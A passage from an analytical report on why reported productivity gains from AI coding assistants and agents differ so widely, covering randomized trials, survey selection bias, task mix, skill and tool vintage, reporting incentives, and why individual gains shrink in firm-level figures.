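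Quality is the hardest outcome to measure, and the available indicators can conflict. In the trials by Cui and colleagues, the share of reviewers who approved a change rose by about 10% at Microsoft, but the share of successful builds (attempts to turn code into a working program) fell by 17% at Accenture. Counting reversed changes captures only the mistakes that someone notices and decides to undo. Some harm takes longer to appear. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) cites a study by He and colleagues in which projects that adopted an AI coding tool sped up for only two months, while their code remained more complex. Its own experiment found that Copilot helped people change existing code but did not reliably help them understand it. They could therefore take longer if they have to change that code again, a delay missed by timing the original task or counting pull requests.

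Wittig and colleagues counted 187 indicators of productivity in the research on coding assistants, and a typical study uses about five of them. Some of the variation between published results must therefore come from differences in what researchers measure rather than in the tasks.

### How much of the spread tasks could explain

The studies that timed fixed tasks, or random samples of people's tasks, are the most comparable with each other.

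| Work | Tools | Speed with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, mature projects (METR) | Early 2025 | 0.84x | 0.72x to 0.98x |
| Unfamiliar code at Google (Paradis and colleagues) | Mid-2024 | 1.27x | 0.97x to 1.67x |
| A small new web server (Peng and colleagues) | Mid-2022 | 2.26x | 1.27x to 9.1x |

The highest of these measured speeds is 2.7 times the lowest, while self-reports range from 1x to 10x. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, the measured range is a little over two fifths as wide as the reported one. According to Demirer and colleagues, published estimates of productivity gains in programming, customer support, law, consulting and writing mostly fall in a narrower range, between 15% and 50%, although they come largely from studies of older tools.

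The factor of 2.7 could be too high or too low. Part of it comes from chance and from differences in participants and tools. METR's result and Peng and colleagues' differ by a factor of only 1.3 at the closest ends of their confidence intervals. But each result is an average that hides differences between individual tasks, and since these trials, agents may have widened the gap between work that suits AI and work that doesn't.

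The speedup from AI should also vary less between entire jobs than between individual tasks, because most jobs contain a mixture of tasks. Suppose two programmers both do tasks like those in METR's trial and tasks like the web server. If the web-server kind took up 20% of one programmer's time before AI and 80% of the other's, their overall speeds with AI would be 0.96x and 1.69x. These differ by a factor of about 1.8, or a quarter of the range of self-reports on the logarithmic scale. If a stronger agent did the web-server kind five times as fast and made no difference to the rest, their speeds would be 1.19x and 2.78x, which differ by a factor of 2.3, or a little over a third of the range.

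Differences in task mix could therefore plausibly account for a quarter to two fifths of the spread. They explain even less of it among people with similar jobs. The 16 Anthropic employees gave answers from 1.3x to 8x, a factor of about six. Even if their work had differed as much as that of the two programmers with the stronger agent, a factor of about 2.6 would remain unexplained. Task mix also poorly explains the highest reports, at least when they refer to the speed of a person's old work. For that work to go ten times as fast, AI would have to eliminate 90% of the total time it used to take, counting meetings, reviews and decisions about what to build.

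## Differences in skill, practice and the date of the tools

Two people doing the same task can gain different amounts from AI because one of them knows the work better, has used AI for longer, or has a better tool. People call all of these "skill", but someone who has one often lacks another. A principal engineer with twenty years' experience may have started using coding agents last month, while a student who has used them daily for a year may be on a free plan with a weaker model.

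### Novices and experts with suggested answers

The best-known evidence that AI helps beginners most comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells software to small American businesses. In late 2020 and early 2021 the company introduced an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that followed each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could send, edit or ignore.

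Workers got the assistant at different times, partly because only two people could train them. The researchers could therefore compare changes in the output of workers who had the tool with changes among colleagues who didn't have it yet. Managers chose who went first, so this wasn't a randomized trial, but the results were similar for about 25 workers whom the company had picked at random for an earlier pilot.

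The assistant raised the number of problems workers resolved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth of workers gained 36%, and the most skilled fifth had no significant gain. New workers normally start at about 1.8 problems per hour, and the assistant added 0.7 in their first month. Workers with more than a year in the job gained nothing. With the assistant, workers with two months' experience did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

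Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked workers by their speed, success rate and customer ratings before they got the tool. Some workers at the bottom of such a ranking have only had a few bad months and would have improved without the tool, but the researchers found no strong sign of this in the raw data.

They attribute the pattern to the assistant passing on the best workers' methods. Its developer had given top performers' chats extra weight in training, so its advice was new to beginners but familiar to experts. With the assistant, the best workers resolved a slightly smaller share of problems and got slightly lower ratings, perhaps because accepting an adequate suggestion was easier than writing a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt the way top performers work. According to MIT Sloan, less experienced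 developers gained more from code completion in the trials by Cui and colleagues.

Two support workers with the same job and the same assistant could therefore truthfully have reported 1.36x and 1x. On a logarithmic scale, that difference covers only about 13% of the range from 1x to 10x.

### Why coding agents could favour experts

A worker can read a suggested reply in seconds and ignore it if it is bad. A coding agent may change twenty files, and someone has to describe the job well enough beforehand and judge the result afterwards, both of which beginners do less well.

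The formula for handing over a task, d + c + (1 − p)·H, shows how this could reverse the pattern. In the invented example below, a novice takes twice as long as an expert to do a job by hand.

| | Time by hand | Time to describe and check | Chance of a usable result | Average time with the agent | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 60 min | 15 min | 80% | 27 min | 2.2x |
| Novice | 120 min | 40 min | 40% | 112 min | 1.07x |
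| Novice who directs the agent as well as the expert | 120 min | 15 min | 80% | 39 min | 3.1x |

Experts already work faster than novices, so an AI agent has less time to save them, but they are more likely to get that saving. Novices gain more from tools that need little direction, as in customer support, while experts can gain more from tools that need a lot. If agents get better at working from vague instructions and checking their own work, novices could again gain more.

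Some evidence from real work fits this account. In Sarkar's study of Cursor's agent, developers with 6.6 more years of work experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often, as Research-Driven Engineering Leadership reports, and differences in role, sector and seniority didn't explain this. With autocomplete, less experienced developers accepted more. But acceptance rates don't measure time saved, and experienced developers may give agents more suitable jobs.

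*Who the Agent Rewards* summarises Anthropic's June 2026 analysis of coding sessions by about 235,000 people. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. Anthropic rated expertise separately for each session, so a senior engineer writing a first mobile app could count as a novice. It based the rating on the session itself, which may have made people look more expert when the work was going well. Success rates also don't measure productivity gains, because a novice who succeeds in 15% of sessions may have been unable to do any of that work alone.

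Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, two agents that programmers run by typing commands. Mid-level engineers merged 21% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one. The increase was larger for more junior engineers and for more senior managers. By length of service, it was largest among the newest and longest-serving staff. The newest may still have been settling into their jobs, although the study excluded anyone with less than six months at the company.

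One comment in Microsoft's staff survey suggests that senior people might benefit even from a slow agent because they have other work to do while it runs. A principal-level developer said that a coding job often took five to ten clarifying prompts, at 10 to 15 minutes per round, but that the waits left time for reviews and meetings. Someone whose whole job is to write code has less to do while waiting.

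Seniority is therefore a poor predictor of who gains from agents. How well someone knows the particular task may be a better predictor, but knowing it well doesn't always help. In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed developers most on the kinds of work they knew best.

### Whether the gain grows or fades

People who are new to a tool might report too small a gain because they are still learning it. They might also report too large a gain because a new tool is exciting and they try it first on the jobs that suit it best. Reported gains should rise over the first few months if learning matters more, and fall if novelty does. The following studies returned to the same people or projects.

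| Study | Tool and period | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | GPT-3 support assistant, 2020–2021 | Clear gain in the first month | Slightly larger in the second month, then steady |
| He and colleagues | Cursor, 2024–2025 | Three to five times as many lines added in the first month | Gain gone after two months |
| Vella and Blincoe | Various coding assistants, October 2024–April 2025 | 84% say their productivity has improved | 84% six months later |
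| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Claude Code and Copilot CLI, January–April 2026 | 29% more merged pull requests in February | 20% more in March and April |

The support assistant had almost no learning curve, even though people changed how they used it. The third of workers who followed the fewest suggestions at first followed under 20% of them, and had raised that share by more than half by the fifth month. But choosing between suggested replies takes little skill, so directing an AI agent may well take longer to learn.

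The strongest evidence for a novelty effect comes from *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), which compared 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor configuration file with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. Output in the Cursor projects jumped and then fell back, but warnings from automated code checkers stayed 30% higher and code complexity 41% higher. Based on the researchers' statistical model, messier code was probably a major reason for the later slowdown. If so, the early gain was partly offset in later months, and a developer who reported 4x in the first month could have been right about that month's lines of code but wrong about the months after it.

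Other explanations are possible. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so one person's burst of work could change the total a lot. People may add the file just as they begin a big push that would have ended anyway, or they may stop using Cursor and leave the file in place. The study by He and colleagues matched projects on their activity over the previous six months, but that can't rule out a burst that starts the same week a project adopts the tool.

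At Microsoft, the gain lasted. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied engineers who were using either agent in the second week of January 2026 and predicted their output from that of Microsoft engineers who never used one. Over almost four months, the users merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain fell from February to the spring, but chance could easily explain the drop. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a false arrival date of October 2025 for the agents and, as expected, found no effect.

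The Microsoft study followed a fixed group of people and used newer tools, which may be why its result differs from the one for Cursor. It doesn't cover what happens after four months, and it was written by employees of Microsoft, which owns Copilot. The early users may also have had more to ship that spring for unrelated reasons. Still, it is better evidence about present-day agents than the Cursor study. It shows neither a quick collapse nor the steady rise that a long learning curve should produce.

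The same paper also reports that engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks with three days of agent use than in weeks with none, and 50% more in weeks with five or more. The increase may partly reflect how many days they worked, since someone who used an agent on five days worked at least five days, while a week without any use may have included a holiday.

In METR's trial, Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of Cursor use. The most favourable evidence for practice comes from Anthropic (2026), which examined a week of Claude conversations in February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The difference was about three points among people doing the same narrow kind of task, and four after further adjustments for the model, country and type of use. However,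 Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded. The comparison is also between different people, and those who found Claude useless had presumably left before six months, a problem Anthropic acknowledges. Even if practice caused the whole difference, a success rate a few points higher wouldn't raise a user's productivity gain from 1.5x to 5x.

People's own ratings barely change with practice. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) asked 95 engineers about their productivity, on a scale from "much worse" to "much better", and asked them again six months later. The second time, 77% gave the same answer, 14% gave a lower one and 9% a higher one. The scale was coarse, so someone whose productivity went from 1.2x to 1.8x could have ticked "somewhat better" both times. But 82% had changed their combination of tools in the meantime, and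 the average number of tools had risen from 1.9 to 2.9. The ratings seem to reflect people's general opinion of AI more than what their current tools do for them.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

Months of use may also be a poor measure of practice, because people use the same tool so differently. *Agentic Much?* (2026) cites observations of 19 developers using Cursor, in which those who handed over a whole task at once succeeded less often than those who split it up. A randomized trial at Anthropic examined such differences more closely, along with their effects on people's own skills.

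In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. More than half had programmed for at least seven years. Half of the 52 could use a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could produce correct code for both tasks, and the others had only documentation and web search. Everyone had 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

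The group with AI took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. That difference could easily be due to chance. Four people without AI ran out of time, while everyone with AI finished, so the time limit may have hidden part of any gain from AI. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, AI saved a significant amount of time. Many participants without AI had got stuck on basic Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints before the main trial. Much of the pilot's speedup may have come from help with Python rather than with the new library.

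The AI group scored about 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI scored about 65%. The gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which the paper describes as 17%, was statistically significant. It was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

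| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
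| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The slowest group took 1.6 times as long as the fastest with the same assistant on the same tasks. These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so weaker programmers may have relied on the assistant more. But the gaps between these groups are large compared with the two-minute difference between the AI and no-AI groups. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

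Agents can give a clearer speedup with a similar drawback. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) found in *(Im)Paired Programming* that coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code, and so poorly prepared to extend it without an agent. Participants knew they understood less but still preferred the agents, which were quick and easy to use. A gain reported right after the first task leaves out any time lost on the next one. That loss may be small if the person always has an agent.

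Using AI can also improve people's own skills. When the support assistant broke down, workers who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than before they got it, and most of the improvement came from those who had followed its advice closely. Support workers had sent each reply themselves and seen how the customer reacted, whereas a programmer can paste in working code without reading it.

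Changes in skill also affect the baseline for every later report, which is how well the person works without AI. A support worker who has learned from the assistant now works faster without it than before, so the assistant adds less even though the worker is doing better than ever. For a programmer who has forgotten how to work by hand, the gain from AI grows even though output hasn't improved.

### A year of new models

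Even someone whose expertise and habits stay the same will have a different tool a year later. In early 2025, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person roughly an hour, and that the length of task models could complete at that success rate had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the tasks become about 3.3 times as long in a year. Productivity needn't rise by the same factor, because people still have to choose, describe and check the work. But a model that can finish half a day's work is useful for different jobs than one that can finish an hour's.

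How people work with the models also changed. Cursor made its agent the default only in February 2025. Microsoft began giving some engineers Claude Code late that year, and use of command-line agents there rose sharply in January 2026. A typical report from early 2025 therefore describes autocomplete and chat, or a first attempt with an agent, while one from 2026 may describe several agents working at once. People also gave agents larger tasks. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual Codex users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold.

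In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi describes Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as step changes in coding ability. Cursor sells access to such models, so it has a reason to describe them that way. METR's randomized pilot gives more direct evidence. Moving from Opus 4.6, released only in February 2026, to Fable 5 produced a 1.8x speedup on a fixed research task. On a logarithmic scale, that is a quarter of the range from 1x to 10x. The study was small and its one task suits AI well, so the effect on most people's work is probably smaller. In METR's survey, people's own estimates also rose, from a recalled 1.3x for March 2025 to 2x a year later.

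People with the same job may also have different tools on the same day. Two large divisions of Microsoft received broad access to Claude Code while most other engineers had only Copilot CLI. Engineers who used only Copilot CLI merged 25% more pull requests in weeks when they used it, compared with 11% for those who used only Claude Code. A company-wide average can therefore depend on which engineers have which tool. These figures don't show that Copilot CLI is the better tool, because the two groups worked in different parts of the company.

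A product's name doesn't always show which model someone used. Paying users of Claude's chat service can choose between models, and Anthropic found that only 55% of their computing and mathematical tasks in February 2026 went to Opus, its most capable model class at the time. Two colleagues who both say they "use Claude" for programming may be describing models that differ considerably in price and ability. The word "agent" is even vaguer because it could refer to many tools. *Agentic Much?* searched about 130,000 GitHub projects for traces of dozens of different agents.

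Reports also use different starting points. METR's trial compared AI with no AI, but Microsoft's engineers had had Copilot in their code editors for years, so their 24% gain is on top of any gain from Copilot. If Copilot had already made them 1.2x as productive, they would now be about 1.5x as productive as they were without AI. As people forget what work was like before AI, more of them will probably compare a new tool with the previous one without saying so.

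Reports can't be compared unless each gives a date and names the tool used. METR's 0.84x comes from Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and Staltz's 7.63x comes from coding agents in the summer of 2026. At METR's estimated rate, the length of task that models could complete would have grown nearly fivefold in the 16 months between them, so both figures could be accurate even if the work had been identical.

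## Who reports, who is studied and which tasks are counted

A survey or trial can collect accurate data and still produce a misleading average because of the people and tasks it leaves out. People choose whether to volunteer an opinion about AI, whether to let researchers time them, and which tasks to submit. Those who gain the most from AI are probably more willing than others to talk about it, but less willing to join an experiment that would make them work without it. Surveys can therefore overestimate the average gain, while experiments can underestimate it.

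### Who volunteers an opinion

Only about 2% of the people METR (2026) emailed answered its survey. Respondents who used AI more, had used it for longer or worked at startups reported larger gains. If such people were also more likely to respond, the published medians are too high.

The error could be large. Suppose that out of 10,000 developers, 7,000 have gained 1.2x from AI and 3,000 have gained 3x. If 1% of the first group and 4% of the second fill in a questionnaire, 120 of the 190 answers come from the second group. The median answer is then 3x, although most developers gained 1.2x. But a low response rate doesn't prove this happened. People who dislike AI also have a reason to respond, and nobody knows what those who ignored the questionnaire would have said.

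*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports a survey of 99 developers that deliberately favored people with a positive view of AI. This is a sensible way to learn how people work with agents, but it can't show what developers in general think of them.

Comparing the output of AI users and non-users has a similar weakness, because the two groups may have differed before AI arrived. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a study that allows both this comparison and a randomized one. In March 2026 Anthropic recruited social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents. It gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. It also followed about 250 researchers who had already adopted agents on their own.

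The voluntary adopters produced more research than the non-adopters, and an automated grader scored their work higher, but the agents may not account for the whole difference. In the randomized comparison, researchers given free access to Claude Code started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but after six months they hadn't submitted or posted more papers. More papers may still follow, since six months is a short time to finish one. The trial also understates the gain over having no AI at all, because many people in the control group used AI too. For example, 28% of them used it to check whether results hold up under different assumptions, compared with 39% of the group given Claude Code.

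It also has its own selection effect, because it excluded everyone who had wanted an agent enough to get one by March. Those who remained were more than a few last holdouts, though, since only 20% of the quantitative social scientists in Anthropic's surveys regularly used coding agents in March, and that share had doubled by October.

### METR's second trial

Refusals had a more serious effect when METR tried to repeat its 2025 trial with newer tools, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The new trial began in August 2025 with 57 open-source developers, who had a median of ten years' experience. Ten had taken part in the first trial. The 57 developers supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR again chose at random which tasks the developers could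 use AI on, but paid them $50 an hour instead of $150.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% to 39% more | 0.84x |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22x |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04x |

Both intervals from the second trial are consistent with no effect. The estimate for the returning developers is very different from the first trial's, but the intervals overlap slightly, and six of the original 16 developers didn't come back. The new developers gained less than the returning ones, which is odd because their projects should have suited AI better, but the intervals are wide enough that chance could explain the difference.

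*METR's developer productivity research* (2026) objects to social media posts that present the 18% as proof of a productivity boost. METR calls its data an unreliable signal. It believes developers' gains had grown by early 2026 but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much.

The main reason is that more developers than before were unwilling to do half their work without AI, even though they could choose the tasks and METR paid them by the hour. One developer from the first trial was torn between wanting to help update the results and enjoying AI too much to give it up. The lower pay probably also put people off. METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more, but it cut the pay while the tools were improving, so no one can tell from the refusals alone how much each contributed.

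The trial had other problems that METR considers less severe. Some developers were less likely to finish a task without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people gave up on the tasks that would have taken longest by hand, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Others did unrelated work while an agent was running and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Some said that when they could use AI, the quality of their work was different, or they wrote a different amount of tests and documentation, so in those cases the trial was comparing the time taken to produce different work.

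METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true gain. This holds only if the people who refused actually gain more from AI, rather than just expecting to or enjoying it more. Expectations were badly wrong in the first trial. One participant in the second compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to Uber, which could be a complaint about effort as much as about time. Still, expectations were somewhat informative, since AI didn't slow developers in the first trial on the tasks where they expected it to help most. The estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, but the size of the error is unknown.

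### The tasks that developers held back

Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The share of tasks held back could be much smaller. If 40% of developers each held back a fifth of their tasks, only 8% of all tasks would be missing.

A small number of missing tasks can still matter if AI helps with them far more than with the rest. One participant admitted avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If that estimate is right, the trial was missing tasks that AI makes ten times faster.

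Two honest measurements of AI's benefit can be far apart. Suppose a developer has tasks that would take ten hours by hand. AI makes seven hours' worth of those tasks 1.1 times as fast and the other three hours' worth four times as fast. The developer submits only the first kind to a trial, but thinks of the second kind when a survey asks about AI.

| Tasks counted | Time by hand | Time with AI | Uplift |
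|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the trial | 7 h | 6.4 h | 1.1x |
| Those the developer thinks of | 3 h | 0.75 h | 4x |
| All of them | 10 h | 7.1 h | 1.4x |

Both multipliers in this example are accurate, the trial's for the tasks it included and the developer's for the tasks that came to mind. Averaging them would give about 2.6x, which overstates the gain. If the trial had missed only one of the three fast hours, it would have measured 1.3x, much closer to the true gain.

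Transcripts of work with coding agents, such as those METR collected from its own staff, have the opposite gap because they leave out everything people did without the agent.

### Trying to correct for what is missing

A writer using the name TFD reanalysed METR's published data from its second trial in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026). AI cut task time by an estimated 6% across the whole sample. The estimated reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted, before random assignment, that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. In a model that let the effect vary by developer, the developer who benefited most saved 25%.

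TFD used these differences to make a rough guess about the missing data. If half of the tasks and developers were missing, and they resembled the ones that benefited most in the data, the overall saving would be about 20%, or a 1.25x speedup. TFD chose assumptions that favor a large speedup and doesn't offer the figure as a best guess. For instance, it tried several thresholds before choosing one hour, leaning towards those that gave a bigger difference. It also doesn't estimate the uncertainty in any of these numbers.

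Assuming that half the tasks are missing is generous, because METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. But the guess may understate how much AI speeds up the missing tasks, because it assumes they are like the best of the observed ones and so leaves out any task that AI shortens from 20 hours to two.

To see how much such tasks could matter, suppose that AI saves 6% of the time on all the work observed in the trial and makes the missing work ten times as fast. If the missing work would take 8% of a developer's hours by hand, the overall gain is 1.15x. If it would take 30%, the gain is 1.45x. A 30% share is possible even if few tasks are missing, because the tasks people dread doing by hand are probably long. But to reach 3x, the median speed gain in METR's 2026 survey, the missing work would have to take more than 70% of a developer's hours by hand.

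Withheld tasks are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the trial and the survey. The developers who refused to take part could account for more of it. The survey also took place later, when tools were better, and asked about the tasks people do now that they have AI. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the relevant surveys date from 2025 or later. Some of the apparent exaggeration in surveys may therefore reflect real improvements in the tools.

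### Experiments that people are willing to join

METR listed six ways to continue its research. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, could persuade more people to take part and follow the rules. Assigning each developer to use AI for all of their work or none of it would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks. But people who are unwilling to do half their work without AI are even less likely to join a study that might require them to do all of it without AI, and this design needs more participants to detect the same effect. Giving participants a fixed task prevents them from choosing their own, but the task may not resemble their normal work.

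The other three options don't need a group without AI. METR plans to keep observing how developers use AI through transcripts and public code, where Claude Code was already writing about 4% of GitHub commits by early 2026. It also wants to combine better survey questions with records of how people spend their time, and to keep testing what agents can do on their own. These methods would miss fewer enthusiasts, but researchers would again have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

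*METR's developer productivity research* expresses doubt that a practical controlled experiment is still possible now that everyone uses AI. METR's later pilot, which compared two AI models on a fixed task, partly solves this problem. Nobody had to work without AI, so people had much less reason to refuse to take part, and nobody could hold back a task, since the task was fixed. Researchers could in principle multiply the results of successive comparisons to cover a longer period, but only if the task stayed the same. The errors in each comparison would also add up.

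If METR again asks people how much salary they would give up to keep AI, it would like to take AI away from some of them for a month. This would give respondents a reason to think harder about what AI is worth to them, although the heaviest users might refuse to take part in this too.

### Reasons to report a high or a low gain

People can also have reasons to change their answers. Some employers have made heavy AI use look like good performance. *What is Tokenmaxxing* (Mousicos, 2026) describes employees who use as much AI as they can to impress managers and co-workers. The name comes from tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and many AI companies charge for.

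Amazon tried such a measure, a leaderboard for token use, which Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) describes as a failure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*, new guidelines told engineers that AI would be central to software development but that using it was not the goal. Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) reports that Amazon also warned that turning token counts into performance targets could raise costs, and asked engineers to judge AI by what it did for customers and the business. By July, ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) was describing tokenmaxxing as a fad in decline, because costs were rising without a similar rise in productivity.

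These reports cover how much people use AI, and don't show that anyone exaggerated a productivity gain in a survey. But an engineer who runs agents to look productive is unlikely to tell their employer that the agents achieved nothing. Usage records can't verify the engineer's answer, because the pressure to look productive inflates them too.

Other workers have reasons to hide their use of AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers relied less on AI recommendations when evaluators could see how much they used them, and their performance suffered. They did so despite knowing that the evaluators had instructions to consider only the workers' likely accuracy. Their fear of being judged for using AI had some basis, since workers who acted as evaluators themselves penalised someone slightly more for following three additional AI recommendations than for giving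 one wrong answer.

People also judge AI use differently depending on who the user is. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, cites research in which people rated work as inferior if they thought AI had helped with it, regardless of its actual quality. Freelancers depend on clients' reviews, so they may have a particularly strong reason to keep quiet about using AI. Experienced workers can sometimes present their AI use as a sign of sophistication. A junior freelancer and a senior engineer with equal gains could therefore describe them very differently in public.

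The clearest attempt to measure concealment in a survey is a study of students. *Underreporting of AI use* notes that survey estimates of AI use can differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. The researchers asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers' use, because people may be more honest about a sensitive habit when the question is about others. According to Alex Imas, one of the researchers, in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, about 60% of the students said they used AI themselves, but the students' estimate for their peers was almost 90%. The most common answer for their own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for others was four to five.

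Concealment may not explain all of that gap, because students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI, as KQED points out. Students are also a poor model for programmers whose employers pay for AI, because students can face accusations of cheating. If workers do hide their use, though, some who report "no gain" will have gained a good deal.

Professional identity can lower the actual gain as well as the reported one. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) summarises research in which developers welcomed AI for reducing drudgery and improving their core work, but limited its use in work that was central to their identity or depended on relationships. A programmer who considers system design the core of the job may choose not to use AI for it. An honest report of 1.2x from that programmer is weak evidence of what AI could do for a colleague who also hands over the design.

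Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI might understate their productivity gains to avoid seeming replaceable, or exaggerate them to show that they have adapted. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, although job postings and layoffs in the most exposed occupations showed no statistically significant response to the technology. The survey did not measure whether this fear affects what workers say about their productivity.

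Organisations that publish productivity figures have interests too. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, notes that GitHub funded the Copilot trial by Peng and colleagues, that McKinsey sells consulting on AI, and that changes in AI use directly affect Stack Overflow's business. The review still describes GitHub's trials as rigorous, but advises readers to take the funding into account.

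Companies with a commercial interest in AI sometimes publish modest results. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Google, reports a survey of more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, a speedup of only about 1.2x for a 40-hour week. Anthropic likewise reported that free access to its own agent hadn't led to more papers. The harder problem is that companies decide which questions to study and which results to release, and outsiders can't count the unpublished studies.

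## Why personal gains shrink in firm and national figures

An engineer may report that AI has doubled their coding speed while the company's finance director sees no effect on its results, and both can be right. If coding makes up 30% of each engineer's job and engineers do a tenth of the company's work, doubling every engineer's coding speed raises each engineer's output by about 18% and the company's by less than 2%. Few finance directors could distinguish a change that small from normal variation in a year's sales. The company may gain even less, because some of the time that AI saves one employee turns into waiting, repairs and extra work for others.

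### The rest of the job

If AI makes a share s of a job k times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before, output rises to

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times its old level. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a whole program gains when one part of it runs faster. If coding is 30% of the job and becomes 2x as fast, the result is 1/(0.7 + 0.15), or about 1.18x.

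| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Gain at 2x | Gain at 10x | Gain if that part took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 6% | 11% | 12% |
| 30% | 18% | 37% | 43% |
| 60% | 43% | 117% | 150% |

Estimates of how much of the work is coding differ. Dubach, in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, cites an analysis by the consulting firm Bain in which writing and testing code took 25% to 35% of the software development process. He also cites Software.com, which monitored 250,000 developers and found that the median one codes for 52 minutes a day, about 11% of a 40-hour week. AI can speed up more of the work than these figures cover, because agents can also look for the cause of a fault, draft documentation and review code. A programmer who uses them for all of that may be closer to the bottom row.

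To get the full 18% gain, the engineer has to cut coding from 30% of the week to about 18% and spend the freed time on design, discussion and review. If they still code for 30% of the week, they will write twice as much code but finish no more features, assuming each feature needs as much of the other work as before. An engineer who likes coding may not cut back, and may be unable to speed up the other work if it depends on colleagues.

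That assumption matters most for large speedups. The company gains more if extra code is useful without a matching amount of other work. If people divide their time as before and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, as in Tamkin and McCrory's calculation, the gain is 23% at 2x and 100% at 10x. The 37% in the table is a reasonable estimate for a team whose features all need review and approval, but it could be far too low for someone building small tools alone.

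### Queues, repairs and other people's time

A team can lose the gain even if every programmer divides their time well. Suppose a team writes 20 code changes a week and its reviewers can handle 24. If AI lets the team write 40, it can still release only 24, a gain of 20%, and the review queue grows by 16 changes every week. If AI-written changes also take 25% longer to review, the reviewers can handle only about 19, so the team releases slightly less than it did before AI. Speeding up review would help much more than speeding up writing further.

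Telemetry from Faros AI, which sells software for analysing engineering work, resembles this example. In June 2025 the company examined records from more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams. Dubach reports that teams using AI heavily finished 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, and that their pull requests were 154% larger. If those averages can be multiplied, the teams merged about five times as much code to complete a fifth more tasks. Review time rose by 91% and bugs by 9%. According to Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, organisation-wide measures of delivery stayed flat.

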